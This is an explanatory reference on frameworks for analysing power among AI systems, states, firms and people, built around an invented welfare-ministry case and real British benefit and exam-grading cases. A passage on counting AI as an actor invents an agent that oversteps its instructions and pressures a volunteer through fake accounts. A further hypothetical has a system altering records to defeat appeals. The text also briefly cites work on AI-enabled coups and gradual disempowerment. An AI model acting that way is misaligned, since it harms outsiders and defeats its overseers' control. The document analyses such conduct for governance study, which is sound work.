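# How to analyse power among AI systems, states, firms and people

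## What power is and what these frameworks are for

The analysis of power among AI systems, states, firms and people is part of AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that steer artificial intelligence. It covers who can get their way, and over whom, as governments, businesses and households hand decisions to software. The basic ideas are old and come from sociology and political science. Most attempts to apply them systematically to AI, by listing the actors, the kinds of power each can use and the checks each has on the others, date from 2025 and 2026.

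An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A welfare ministry rents an AI system from a company to decide disability benefit claims. The system processes the claimant's form, medical letters and tax records, and returns a decision with a paragraph of reasons. A caseworker can overrule it, but must justify each reversal in writing and has forty claims to clear by evening. The company runs the model on its own servers and updates it whenever it chooses. The contract comes up for renewal after three years. Rejected claimants can appeal.

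People who know this office well could argue that power lies with the ministry, the company, the caseworkers, the claimants or the model, partly because they would mean different things by "power". The ministry pays, writes the rules and could cancel the contract. But it has let go most of the staff who used to decide claims by hand, so cancelling would leave it with a queue it cannot clear, and the company knows that. The caseworkers formally have the final say but seldom use it. Claimants have votes, a right of appeal and perhaps a sympathetic local newspaper. On most days, the output of a model that nobody in the building can explain determines who gets the money.

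### Getting one's way

Most later writers start from Max Weber's definition in *Economy and Society* (1922). He defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, the ministry can have power over the company without winning every dispute. And because the basis doesn't matter, a bargaining position counts as much as a law. For example, the company has power over the ministry if it doubles the price at renewal and the ministry objects but pays, having found that moving to another supplier would take two years.

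It does not have authority, which Weber carefully distinguished from power. A monopolist can dictate terms, and a big bank can force other banks into a cartel, without anyone complying because they were ordered to. Authority requires command and obedience, and normally a belief that the command is legitimate. The ministry has that over its caseworkers. Weber used "discipline" to mean obedience that habit has made prompt and automatic, which describes rather well the caseworker who accepts the thirtieth refusal of the day without opening the file. The definition does not settle whether that caseworker is obeying the ministry, the company or the system.

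The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed a definition closer to a test: A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and commands the traffic to keep right has no power over drivers who were keeping right anyway, but a policeman who sends them down a side street does. The ministry can apply this test by comparing caseworkers' decisions with and without the system, rather than relying on conflicting impressions. Suppose that caseworkers deciding alone would grant seventy claims in a hundred, and that they grant fifty-five with the system's recommendation on the screen. In at least fifteen cases, something has got them to do what they would not otherwise have done.

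Finding out who is behind the fifteen takes more work. Dahl pointed out that an exercise of power has to come before the response to it. He imagined a corporation whose president announces policies that everyone obeys at once. An investigator then learns that the head of sales proposed every one of them. Similarly, the minister signs each new threshold for refusal, but the company's account manager might have drafted them all.

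### What never comes up, and what people stop wanting

Dahl went on to study who ran New Haven. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* (2021), Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, judged the most influential people to be those whose proposals succeeded, and found that different people were most influential in each area. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses the power to stop an issue from arising. A citizens' commission in New Haven had never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it was close to powerless. They replied that it was just as plausible that the commission was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dispute.

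The ministry's files could leave the same doubt. Three years of minutes show that the company never refused a request. Either the company is obliging, or officials learned early on not to ask for certain things, such as an outside audit of the model.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to safe issues. The ministry's appeal form has this effect without anyone intending it. It has boxes for a wrong income figure and a missing letter, but none for the complaint that a machine should not be judging a person's pain from a form, so that complaint goes unheard even though nobody has rejected it. Bachrach and Baratz had a decent answer to the objection that no researcher can observe a decision that never happened: the grievance is observable, and so are the rules and habits that suppress it. An investigator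 could compare what claimants tell an advice centre with the boxes on the form.

That works only if a grievance exists. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes considered cases where none exists because power has already shaped what people want. Claimants who have read enough confident refusal letters may conclude that they were never entitled to benefits and stop applying. Caseworkers may come to think that a good decision is one that agrees with the system. Spending on benefits would then fall without any open dispute or suppressed complaint.

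This is the hardest kind of power to establish, because people who are content and people whom somebody has taught to be content give the same answers to a survey. Lukes discussed steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with poisoned air, and Baldwin objects that the discussion keeps assuming clean air would have cost no jobs. If it would have, the workers may have knowingly accepted the pollution to keep their jobs. Similarly, a claimant may sincerely prefer a machine's answer in two days to a hearing in eight months. Lukes conceded in the 2005 edition that people's interests are multiple and conflicting, and that power over someone can benefit them, as a parent's or a teacher's may. The ministry can therefore conclude little either way from claimants' quiet acceptance. It would learn more from whether claimants still prefer the machine once they know how it decides, or once the wait for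 a human is down to two weeks.

Baldwin thinks textbooks get the history wrong when they present these views as three rival concepts, each wider than the one before, as they tend to do. Dahl's 1957 definition already covers control of the agenda and the shaping of wants, since both are ways to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl, though labelled a one-dimensional theorist, once worked out some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin reads the dispute as being about how to detect power. Lukes accepts that Dahl's definition covers all three views, but considers it too broad to guide research.

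Baldwin's reading seems better for practical work, because it lets people agree on a broad definition of power and then argue about where to look for it. Stead and Hobbs (2026) do roughly this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They borrow from Weber and define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". This definition is broad enough to cover a doubled price, a missing box on a form and a change in what claimants hope for.

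### Relations and resources

Bachrach and Baratz argued that power over someone depends on what that person cares about, so it is a mistake to say that the company "has" power because it owns the servers, the model and the data. They gave the example of a sentry who levels the same gun at three men who care about different things, and shouts "halt". A trained soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the gun had no effect. A saboteur runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him dead, which is force, and shows that the threat failed. A man who wants to die walks on deliberately, and so gets the sentry to do his will.

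The company's gun is its ability to switch the system off. Against a ministry that has kept two hundred trained caseworkers and a paper procedure, the threat is worth little. Against one that has dismissed them, it is worth a doubled price. The company's resources are identical in both situations. (Bachrach and Baratz went further and counted as power only compliance out of fear of a sanction, which would exclude authority altogether. One can take the lesson of the sentry without that restriction.)

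Resources still deserve attention because an outsider can see them. Chips, contracts and revenue leave records, while a concession that an official made in advance to avoid an argument usually leaves none. Dahl called resources the "base" of power, inert until somebody exploits it. He accepted that researchers study bases on the supposition that a difference there will probably produce a difference in how others respond, but someone has to check that supposition. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists reducing power to resources such as money as a common pitfall in measuring power.

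The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out a deeper objection from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. If power is something people hold in amounts, then domination must mean that a few people have most of it. Young argued that in societies like the United States, power is widely dispersed, yet people are still tightly dominated. The ministry could easily be an example. The official follows the procurement rules, the company meets the terms of its contract, and the caseworker keeps up with the quota. Each can truthfully say they have little discretion, but the claimant still cannot get a hearing. An analyst who looks only for the actor with the most power will miss this kind of domination.

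Theorists have also long disagreed about whether power has to be over other people. Weber and Dahl wrote about power over others. Thomas Hobbes meant a person's present means to some future good, and Hannah Arendt meant the human ability to act together, so both saw power primarily as power to do something. The AI system gives the ministry the power to clear a year's backlog in a week, and nobody need lose by it. The ministry could also use this capacity to re-examine every existing recipient every month, which is power over them. Claimants can gain power in Arendt's sense too. If fifty of them pool their letters, they may discover that the model turns down almost everyone with a certain diagnosis, which none of them could have shown alone.

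Lukes came to treat power over others as one kind of power to act, while other theorists hold that the two are separate concepts. Stead and Hobbs's definition covers both, which is convenient but makes them easy to confuse. For example, news of a more capable model is evidence about what its owner can now do, but we need separate evidence to tell whether anyone else has become less able to resist.

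### What a framework adds to a list of worries

A critic of the ministry could list problems: wrongful refusals, bias against some groups, dependence on one supplier, and caseworkers who forget how to judge a claim. These criticisms may all be fair, but readers can't tell from the list what it leaves out. Next year's list will have different items, and two lists can differ without contradicting each other.

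With a framework, the analyst fixes the actors, the kinds of power and the relations in advance and then has to fill in every entry. Four actors (people, states, firms and AI systems) make twelve pairs, because a state's power over a firm differs from a firm's power over a state. With five kinds of power, there are sixty entries. Many will be dull, but one covers what claimants can do to the company. In the ministry's case, that entry is almost empty because claimants have no contract with the company, don't buy from it, and send their appeals to the ministry. A list of worries would probably have missed this, since nothing happened. If the analyst fills in the same table before the contract and again at renewal, the changes are easy to see. The company can also dispute a specific entry with evidence.

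This openness to dispute is a major reason to do such work. Kim and colleagues want to make power "legible—and thereby contestable". Stead and Hobbs hope a shared vocabulary will help researchers and policymakers compare risks with historical cases and see where to intervene.

Relying on one framework risks deciding the answer in advance. Bachrach and Baratz noticed that sociologists who studied power in American communities consistently found it centralised, while political scientists consistently found it widely spread. They blamed each discipline's assumptions and methods. The same could happen at the ministry. Someone who reads the statutes will find a strong state, someone who counts servers will find a strong company, and someone who interviews caseworkers about their right to overrule may find strong caseworkers. The error shows when an analyst's conclusion stays the same from one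 office to the next and changes only with the method. The easiest protection is to examine one relation in two ways, such as through the contract and through what happened the last time the two sides disagreed.

The main frameworks cover different parts of the problem. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) drops Dahl's restriction of power to people and their organisations, treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, and maps five kinds of power among the four actors. Kim and colleagues propose a composite index of the power that groups such as governments and the technology sector hold over one another. Stead and Hobbs offer a three-part test for extreme concentration of power: AI enables a few actors to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes entrenched. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes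 how people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces the human work that institutions depend on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state.

Together, the frameworks suggest an order of work. An analyst first decides who counts as an actor, chooses which kinds of power to track, and maps who can check whom. The analyst can then use that map to follow the moves and countermoves between states and AI companies and to trace how a shift in one place spreads to others. The next steps are to measure power, judge whether a concentration is dangerous or ordinary, estimate the routes to an extreme one, and choose remedies. The early steps constrain the later ones. For example, an analyst who measures the ministry's dependence before deciding whether the AI system is an actor or part of the company can't tell whose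 power the measurement describes.

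## Deciding who counts as an actor

Most of the actors at the welfare ministry are easy to list: the ministry itself, the company, the caseworkers and the claimants. The AI system is harder to classify. An actor here is a person, group, organisation or system whose decisions others must respond to and cannot easily bypass. If the AI system meets that definition, it holds some of the power itself; otherwise, the analyst has to trace every refusal it produces to whoever else is responsible.

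Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as actors. They argue that society has rested on a balance among people, states and firms (which they call "enterprises"), and that some AI systems are now a fourth party to it. By their criterion, an entity is an actor if other actors orient their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They make no claims about consciousness or personhood.

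Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue from the history of the corporation. People came to treat companies as actors by bargaining with them, suing them and regulating them, not by discovering that they have minds. The law made this existing practice workable by letting a company own property and go to court in its own name. The researchers see the same habit forming around AI. A bank freezes an account because a fraud detector flagged it, and a hiring manager interviews the applicants whom a screening program let through. They think the bank and the manager are responding to another actor's decision rather than using a tool.

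The ministry's system easily meets the criterion. Caseworkers organise their day around its output, claimants appeal against its refusals, and a caseworker with forty claims to clear by evening has time to justify only a few reversals in writing. But a traffic light comes close to meeting it too. Drivers plan around it, treat red as an instruction and can't lawfully ignore it. So whether the system counts as an actor depends largely on what else Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues require.

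### Qualities and capabilities

They describe four qualities of an AI system that works as an actor. One is "distributed collective intelligence", which means that the system combines information from more people and sources than any individual could, as a fraud detector does with payments across a whole financial network. Another is "normative embeddedness", which means that technical choices contain value judgements. In one of their examples, a healthcare algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had historically spent less on them.

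"Operational opacity" means that even the designers can't fully trace how the system reached an output, as is usual with a neural network of billions of adjustable numbers. "Infrastructural embeddedness" means that an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around the system. For example, staff in a personnel department that has screened applicants with software for years may no longer know how to work without it.

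Two of these qualities aren't unique to AI. A tax code is full of value judgements about marriage and home ownership, and no finance ministry could remove it quickly. Embeddedness also depends at least as much on the organisation as on the software. The welfare ministry's system, for example, is hard to remove mainly because the ministry let its staff go.

The five capabilities concern what such systems do. The middle column gives examples from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, and the last column applies each capability to the ministry.

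| Capability | Example | At the welfare ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: classifying and interpreting information | A credit-scoring model defines who is financially trustworthy | The system treats some medical letters as strong evidence and others as weak |
| Decisional: narrowing choices or settling outcomes, even where a human formally decides | Hiring software determines which applicants advance | The system puts a refusal in front of a caseworker |
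| Implementation: acting without human review | A fraud detector freezes a bank account | In effect, every refusal that a caseworker accepts unread |
| Coordination: steering many people's behaviour at once | Navigation software redirects traffic across a city | Little, since the system handles each claim alone |
| Norm-setting: rewarding some behaviour, so that people adapt | Job applicants tailor their CVs to automated screening | Doctors learn which phrases get a claim through |

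These are all effects, and the list doesn't show whose purposes they serve. The last column would be the same whether the company had deliberately tuned the system to refuse more claims or nobody there had noticed it was refusing more.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude some very influential things. The housing market is not an actor on their account, even though families arrange their lives around house prices and can't bypass them, because a market is the sum of many participants' behaviour. It can't initiate anything, and nobody can trace a particular decision back to it. They class the media as an environment and culture as a context for similar reasons. An AI system does count, because it has boundaries (a particular algorithm, its training data, the place where someone deployed it), produces separate outputs, and gives regulators and claimants something definite to regulate or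 contest. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from an extra requirement that an actor be a bounded, organised entity. Under the three-part criterion alone, the housing market would be a borderline case.

### Borrowed legitimacy

According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, AI systems also differ from the other actors in why people accept their decisions. A state can point to its constitution and elections, a firm to its customers and contracts, and a protest movement to its members. An AI system has only the standing its adopters give it. When a ministry starts to use one, staff and claimants tend to see its outputs as neutral and efficient, and the scores it produces take on some of the ministry's authority. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this "delegated procedural legitimacy". They see it as an extension of Weber's legal-rational authority, which rests on rules and offices, but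 without the accountability he assumed would come with the office.

They think trust in a model is fragile because a model can't explain, apologise and promise reform when a policy fails, as a minister can. A single notorious failure may therefore destroy trust in the model and damage trust in the ministry as well. Two of their cases come from Britain, and the original reports support only part of what they conclude from those cases.

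In one example, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that an automated detector of housing benefit fraud at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, that claimants had no meaningful way to contest this, and that criticism forced the department to pause parts of the system. The Guardian made the figure public in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which reports that the tool uses neither AI nor machine learning. The department's guidance, *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, last updated in 2021, describes applying regression equations, which are standard statistical formulas, to facts such as a claimant's age, gender, savings and type of tenancy.

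The department scored every claim in the country and marked the 400,000 riskiest. Council staff then reviewed marked claims by asking the claimants for evidence. The Guardian reported that staff found errors in 37% of these cases in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after, compared with 64% in an earlier pilot. The pause that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention seems to involve another system. The department had stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by an AI-based detector, which the newspaper discusses in connection with universal credit, a different benefit.

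The headline number is uncertain. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the data, gives a higher figure of almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount, which was 200,000 more than the department should have expected.

According to Big Brother Watch, councils had very little discretion over whom to review, so for most people a flag meant a review, and thousands who didn't respond in time had their benefit suspended or stopped. The system was hard for councils to bypass because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had made it so, and the department could change that. Its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) tells councils that there is "no requirement to follow the DWP risk score order" and that they should use local knowledge to choose which cases to review first.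 The model still scores every claim, but it now constrains councils much less because officials changed the instruction.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that ordinary legal and bureaucratic mechanisms can't repair this kind of failure, but at least one claimant seems to have had some success with them. Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024) describes a single mother of three who lost her benefit for not supplying information and ran up more than £20,000 in rent arrears. The council agreed to pay after her lawyers served grounds for judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision. It is only suspected that the algorithm had prompted the council to look at her claim.

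The other case is the grading of A-levels, the exams that most English school-leavers take before university. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted estimated grades and ranked their pupils, and the exam regulators adjusted the results using "statistical standardisation models" (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020). The adjustment lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to the education magazine Tes (*A levels 2020*, 2020). The English regulator, Ofqual, said there was no evidence of bias, but Tes noted that Ofqual's own statistics showed a higher proportion of poorer pupils dropping below a C.

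Ofqual then gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, so the few students the model had favoured kept their higher grades. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the government abandoned the algorithm entirely because its opacity had made the decisions impossible to defend. The opacity was also largely Ofqual's choice. It held back the full details until results day, partly so that pupils couldn't work out their grades early, as Dickens reported in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*. By December it had published the computer code, according to its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020).

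The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) also defended the model publicly, pointing out that Ofqual had devised it after a consultation that received more than 12,000 responses. When Ofqual later apologised, it pointed out that its approach was in line with a direction from the Education Secretary. Both statements can be true. Saying that "the algorithm" downgraded the students leaves out the roles of both the department and Ofqual.

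The two cases support the idea that the legitimacy is borrowed. When the grades lost public confidence, the regulator had to apologise. The cases give much less support to the idea that such failures can't be fixed by ordinary means. And since both systems were conventional statistical models, they can't show that AI has created a new kind of authority.

### A list without AI

Kim and colleagues leave AI off their list of actors. They define power as "a relation among human actors", following a textbook that Dahl co-wrote, and name four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They know that other researchers study the power of algorithms themselves, but want their index to capture the groups that shape the algorithms, actively or passively. In their scheme, a capable model is one of the technology sector's resources, along with its money, data and chips.

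The two lists also differ on other actors. Kim and colleagues treat academia as a separate group because it trains the industry's researchers and influences what they work on. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign a university to the state or to firms, depending on who funds it and whom it answers to. An insurer that uses AI to assess claims but doesn't build it is a firm on the four-actor list but has no obvious place on the other, where the only businesses are technology companies.

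Kim and colleagues offer their groups only as a starting point. They acknowledge that a start-up and a giant corporation have different kinds of power, and suggest that the technology sector might need to be split into ten entries. They would leave the final breakdown to a panel of experts. The same caution applies at the ministry, where "the state" includes a minister, several hundred caseworkers and an appeals tribunal. The tribunal can overturn the minister's decisions, and the caseworkers can quietly frustrate them. An analyst who treats all three as one actor will miss some of the most useful checks in the case. It makes sense to split a group whenever its members can obstruct one another on the question at hand.

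### Does the label hide the owner?

The main objection to counting AI as a fourth actor is that it hides the people who direct the AI. Suppose the company updates the model so that it requires stronger medical evidence, and refusals rise by five in a hundred. An analyst who has listed the system as an actor would record that AI has gained power over claimants, but would record no gain for the company, even though the company made the change and could reverse it tomorrow. The company benefits from this mistake because it can tell reporters that the system reached its own conclusions.

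Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Amazon's experimental recruiting tool as evidence that AI's legitimacy is fragile. Amazon scrapped the tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The example seems to help the objectors, because it is at least as good evidence that the tool had no power over Amazon.

They reply that the claim is about function. A corporation is an actor even though directors run it, and calling it one doesn't require believing it has a soul or excusing the directors. They acknowledge that their framework does not settle who should answer for harm. This reply deals with the charge that they are treating software as a person, but it deals less well with the worry about misplaced power. The corporate precedent is also only partly reassuring. A company has assets that a court can seize, which a rented model lacks, and one reason people set up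 companies is to protect their own money from the company's debts.

Stead and Hobbs define power in terms of the outcomes an actor favours, which gives a better way to decide who counts as one. A flood determines where people can live, but nobody lists the river as an actor, because it doesn't favour any outcome. A scoring system can likewise affect hundreds of thousands of people without pursuing anything beyond what its owner or user set it to do. To decide whether a system is an actor, an investigator can ask whether it ever pursues an outcome that neither its owner nor its user wants. The investigator can judge this from the system's conduct, roughly as a court infers a company's intentions, without settling whether the system has an inner life.

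In an invented example of such conduct, a firm rents an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to repair the firm's own software and tells it not to change anyone else's. The agent submits code to an outside project anyway. When the volunteer who runs the project rejects the code, the agent opens several fake accounts and uses them to press the volunteer to accept it. Neither the firm nor the agent's owner wanted the agent to do this.

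Humans gave the agent internet access, which explains how it could reach an outsider but not why it did. Perhaps it mistook the project for part of a simulation. An investigator could test this by replaying the task many times and telling the agent that the volunteer is a real person. If the fake accounts appeared just as often, a misunderstanding would be a weak explanation.

The housing benefit score shows nothing like this. It performed far worse than in its pilot, but poor forecasts don't show that it had a purpose that conflicted with the department's. The department also had a reason to keep using it, because each pound spent on reviews in 2021–22 saved £2.71, according to The Guardian. The score affected claimants only because officials told councils to act on it.

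The three-part criterion is useful for identifying systems that matter a great deal to other people, but these two examples show that it can't be used to determine whose power those systems exercise. The benefit score meets the criterion fairly well, at least for the years when councils had little choice about whom to review. The invented agent barely meets it, because one volunteer has to deal with the agent and hardly anyone else has to arrange their behaviour around it. Yet only the agent acts in ways that we can't attribute to its owner's or its user's wishes.

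### Handing decisions over on purpose

People may also deliberately hand decisions to AI systems. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this "the handover", a term from the political theorist David Runciman, and agree with him that it has already begun. A ministry might think it safe to hand over tasks as long as it still decides policy.

But deciding disability claims can grow from a task into policy. Someone who decides all of them, with almost no reversals, comes close to setting the country's policy on who counts as disabled, even though nobody voted to hand that over. Whether anyone can still take the decisions back therefore matters more to an analyst than the size of each decision. A ministry that delegates every claim has kept its power if it could return to human decisions next month, but has lost some of it if it could not, regardless of the contract's terms.

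### A rule for counting

This reference counts an AI system as a separate actor when its conduct departs from what its owner and its user want. Otherwise, it assigns the system's power to whoever can direct or withdraw it. This rule is the reference's own and does not come from any of the frameworks.

To count as an actor, the system has to depart from the wishes of both its owner and its user. If the company secretly tunes the model to make the ministry more dependent on it, the model works against its user but does what its owner wants, so the power is the company's. An ordinary fault isn't enough. A bug that makes the system refuse everyone born on 29 February serves nobody, but it doesn't work towards anything and stays fixed once an engineer corrects it. A series of steps towards some result is a stronger sign, especially if the system takes a new step after somebody blocks the last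 one. The fake accounts that the invented agent opened after the volunteer turned it down would be an example.

Here, "can" means "is able to in practice". The ministry has a legal right to cancel, but it would then have nobody to decide the claims. If no one can direct or withdraw a system, the analyst should list that system as an actor too, since its power could belong to nobody else.

By this rule the ministry's system is not an actor, and people hold the power behind the fifteen lost grants in every hundred. To find out which people, the analyst could ask the ministry to relax its own rules on a sample of past claims, and then ask the company to rerun the same sample on last year's model. Refusals that disappear in the first trial reflect the ministry's power, and those that disappear in the second reflect the company's. Caseworkers share this power to the extent that they can overrule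 the system in practice, but their share is probably small while they must justify each reversal in writing.

An analyst can wrongly count the system as an actor or wrongly leave it out. If it is wrongly counted, its power will rise and fall only with the company's updates. If it is wrongly left out, the analyst will credit someone with outcomes they tried to prevent. Suppose the system began to alter claimants' records so that its refusals would survive an appeal, and kept finding new ways to do so while the company and the ministry both tried to stop it. Recording that as the company's power would be a mistake, even though a court might still hold the company liable.

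## Choosing which kinds of power to track

The company can get its way with the ministry by raising the price, withholding its error figures, or telling a newspaper that the old caseworkers were slower and no fairer. An analyst who tracks only money will notice the price and miss the other two methods. The kinds of power an analyst tracks therefore limit what the analysis can find. Published lists of these kinds differ more than their similar wording suggests.

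### Five kinds, four actors

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues sort power by the means an actor uses. Economic power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources such as capital, labour and financial incentives. Actors exercise it through capital markets, banks and supply chains. Epistemic power is control over data and over what people accept as fact, exercised through research institutions, databases and information networks. The company has some epistemic power because only it knows how often the model errs.

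Narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret facts and what they want or believe. It is exercised through the media, social platforms and other channels of communication. The minister uses it by describing a rise in refusals as a crackdown on waste. Authoritative power is the ability to command because others accept the commander's right to do so, and it depends on democratic institutions, company governance and the law. Physical power is the ability to use or threaten force, or to control movement and access to places. The armed forces, the police and whoever controls critical infrastructure have it, as does, to a small degree, the guard at the door of the benefits office.

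The grid below gives one of their examples for each actor and kind.

| Kind of power | People | States | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Labour | Taxation | Pricing | Buying things autonomously |
| Epistemic | Open-source knowledge | Official statistics | Ownership of data | Generating synthetic data |
| Narrative | Social movements | Censorship | Marketing | AI companions |
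| Authoritative | Voting | Courts | Contracts | Diagnoses that people rely on |
| Physical | Mass protest | Armed forces | Ownership of industrial plant | Robots |

This grid has twenty cells, whereas a full analysis has sixty, because it shows what each actor can use but not against whom. For the ministry, the last column is empty because the system there doesn't count as an actor, so its effects belong in other columns. For example, the weight the model gives to a doctor's letter goes under the company's epistemic power if the company chose it, or under the state's if the ministry did.

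### Where the list comes from

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite two works for their five kinds of power. One is *The Sources of Social Power*, a history in several volumes in which the sociologist Michael Mann explains societies by four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the need for meaning and shared norms, and economic power from the need to produce and distribute goods. Mann defines military power as "the social organization of concentrated and lethal violence" and political power as the centralised regulation of life in a territory (definitions quoted in *Michael Mann on power*, 2013).

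The newer list keeps economic power almost unchanged but splits ideological power into epistemic and narrative power. The teaching summary *Sources of power* gives Mann's 1986 definition of ideological power as the social organisation of knowledge and meaning. Knowledge corresponds roughly to epistemic power, and meaning to narrative power. The split is useful at the ministry because the company holds a great deal of data about claimants but has almost no public voice. The newer list also broadens military power into physical power, which includes barriers such as locked doors.

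The largest change was to replace political power with authoritative power. For Mann, authority is a way of exercising power from any of the four sources. Power is authoritative when someone gives commands and others knowingly obey, which is most common in armies and governments but happens in every organisation. It is diffuse when it spreads without a commander, as when a market constrains people in ways that seem to them impersonal or even natural. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat authority as a separate kind of power, so they can attribute it to firms and voters as well as to states. But they have no matching category for diffuse power. Suppose doctors pass on the phrases that get a claim approved, until every medical letter in the region reads alike. Nobody ordered this, and it is hard to say which actor's cell it belongs in.

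The other work, *Power in International Politics* by the political scientists Barnett and Duvall (2005), rejects the idea that a list of levers could cover every kind of power. It defines power by its effects on people's capacity to determine their own circumstances and fate. Power may work through what existing actors do to one another or through the social relations that make them the actors they are, and either kind may work directly or at a distance. These two distinctions give four forms, shown here with examples from the ministry.

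| | Direct | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Through what actors do to one another | Compulsory: the company doubles its price and the ministry pays | Institutional: the appeal form has no box for some complaints |
| Through relations that make actors what they are | Structural: an applicant must disclose everything to an office that discloses little | Productive: the category "fit for work" changes how people see themselves and others |

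Structural power is the least intuitive of these. The classic examples are master and slave, and capital and labour. In each pair, neither position exists without the other, and each position gives the people in it different capacities and influences what they think they want. Similarly, someone is a claimant only in relation to an office that can grant or refuse a claim. Whoever the two people are, the claimant has to hand over bank statements and medical history, while the caseworker hands over nothing.

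Barnett and Duvall find the historian E. H. Carr's older distinctions between military, economic and propaganda power useful, but only as refinements of compulsory power. They would say the same of most of the five kinds. In their scheme, even authority can be used to compel, as when an international organisation uses its expert or legal standing to make a government change course. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues keep the idea that power lies in relations rather than possessions, and their narrative power overlaps somewhat with productive power. But their grid leaves out structural power, because every cell belongs to a named actor and structural power comes with a position that anyone might fill.

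The omission would matter if the ministry replaced the company with a competitor. On the grid, one firm's entries would fall and another's would rise, which looks like a large shift even though the ministry might still face the same price and the claimants the same form. An analyst can recover some of what the grid misses by imagining each holder of power replaced by a rival. Any power the rival would inherit belongs to the position, while anything that would leave with the old holder, such as a patent or a friendship with the minister, belongs to that holder. This takes an afternoon, whereas crossing the five kinds with the four forms for all twelve pairs of actors would make 240 cells, which nobody would fill in carefully.

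### What other lists pick up

A refused disability claim costs the claimant money, so an analyst with the five kinds will probably record it as economic power. It may also deny the claimant something the law promises. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, separate these by sorting power into three domains: violence, markets and rights. In each domain, they look for three types of power, which they trace to Lukes. Instrumental power is direct and observable influence, such as lobbying. Structural power is the advantage of a position, such as being too big to fail, and discursive power shapes what people want and consider normal. ("Structural" is a treacherous word here. Srivastava and Bullock include control of the agenda, which Barnett and Duvall would call institutional.)

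In the rights domain, Srivastava and Bullock point out that governments can use AI to influence what citizens think the law entitles them to. If the ministry's refusal letter mentions the right of appeal only in small print, few claimants may know about it after three years, even though the law and the budget haven't changed. Srivastava and Bullock also describe courts that benchmark judges' decisions against an AI system's. The ministry does something similar when it makes caseworkers justify in writing each reversal of the model's answer, which treats that answer as the norm.

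They warn that instrumental power is the easiest to observe and therefore the easiest to build into an assessment. But the borders between their categories are no clearer than those between the five kinds of power. They put welfare fraud detection under markets because it brings in money for the state, but a claimant whom the software wrongly accused would surely put it under rights.

None of this explains what the ministry can do with the new software that it couldn't do with the old. The most useful account of that is in *The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper by Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), which calls AI a "general-purpose power technology". Starting from Dahl's definition, they argue that exercising power takes work, and they sort this work by how it changes behaviour. A restriction makes an action difficult or impossible, as when automatic brakes cut short the 2016 lorry attack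 on a Berlin Christmas market. An incentive rewards or punishes an action. An instruction tells someone what to do, and persuasion gets them to do it voluntarily.

All four interventions need somebody or something to collect data, process it and act. A speed camera bounces radio waves off a car, works out its speed, reads its number plate, finds the driver in a database and triggers a fine. Making data easier to process extends the reach of whoever is in charge. The United States government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but two years to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census with punched-card machines.

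Shevlane and Dafoe name four AI capabilities that help with every type of intervention, and each has a use at the ministry:

- **Using many types of data.** The old software could compare an income figure with a limit. The new system can also process a scanned letter about a claimant's pain.
- **Identifying individuals.** It could help to match a claimant to records held under another name.
- **Evaluating behaviour.** It can judge whether someone's account of their daily life meets a loosely worded rule.
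- **Predicting responses.** It might be able to estimate who would appeal against a refusal.

The last of these deserves attention because if anyone tuned the system to refuse the people least likely to appeal, the appeal rate would fall, and the ministry could present this as a sign of better decisions. An investigator could check for this by comparing claims of similar merit to see whether those from people who seldom appeal are refused more often.

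Their category of instructions also draws attention to the caseworkers. Before the telegraph, governments had to let diplomats and naval captains abroad use their own judgement. A US admiral complained that afterwards an officer became "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". The ministry has likewise gained power over its own staff, who used to decide claims by themselves. The four-actor grid shows this only if the analyst divides the state into separate actors.

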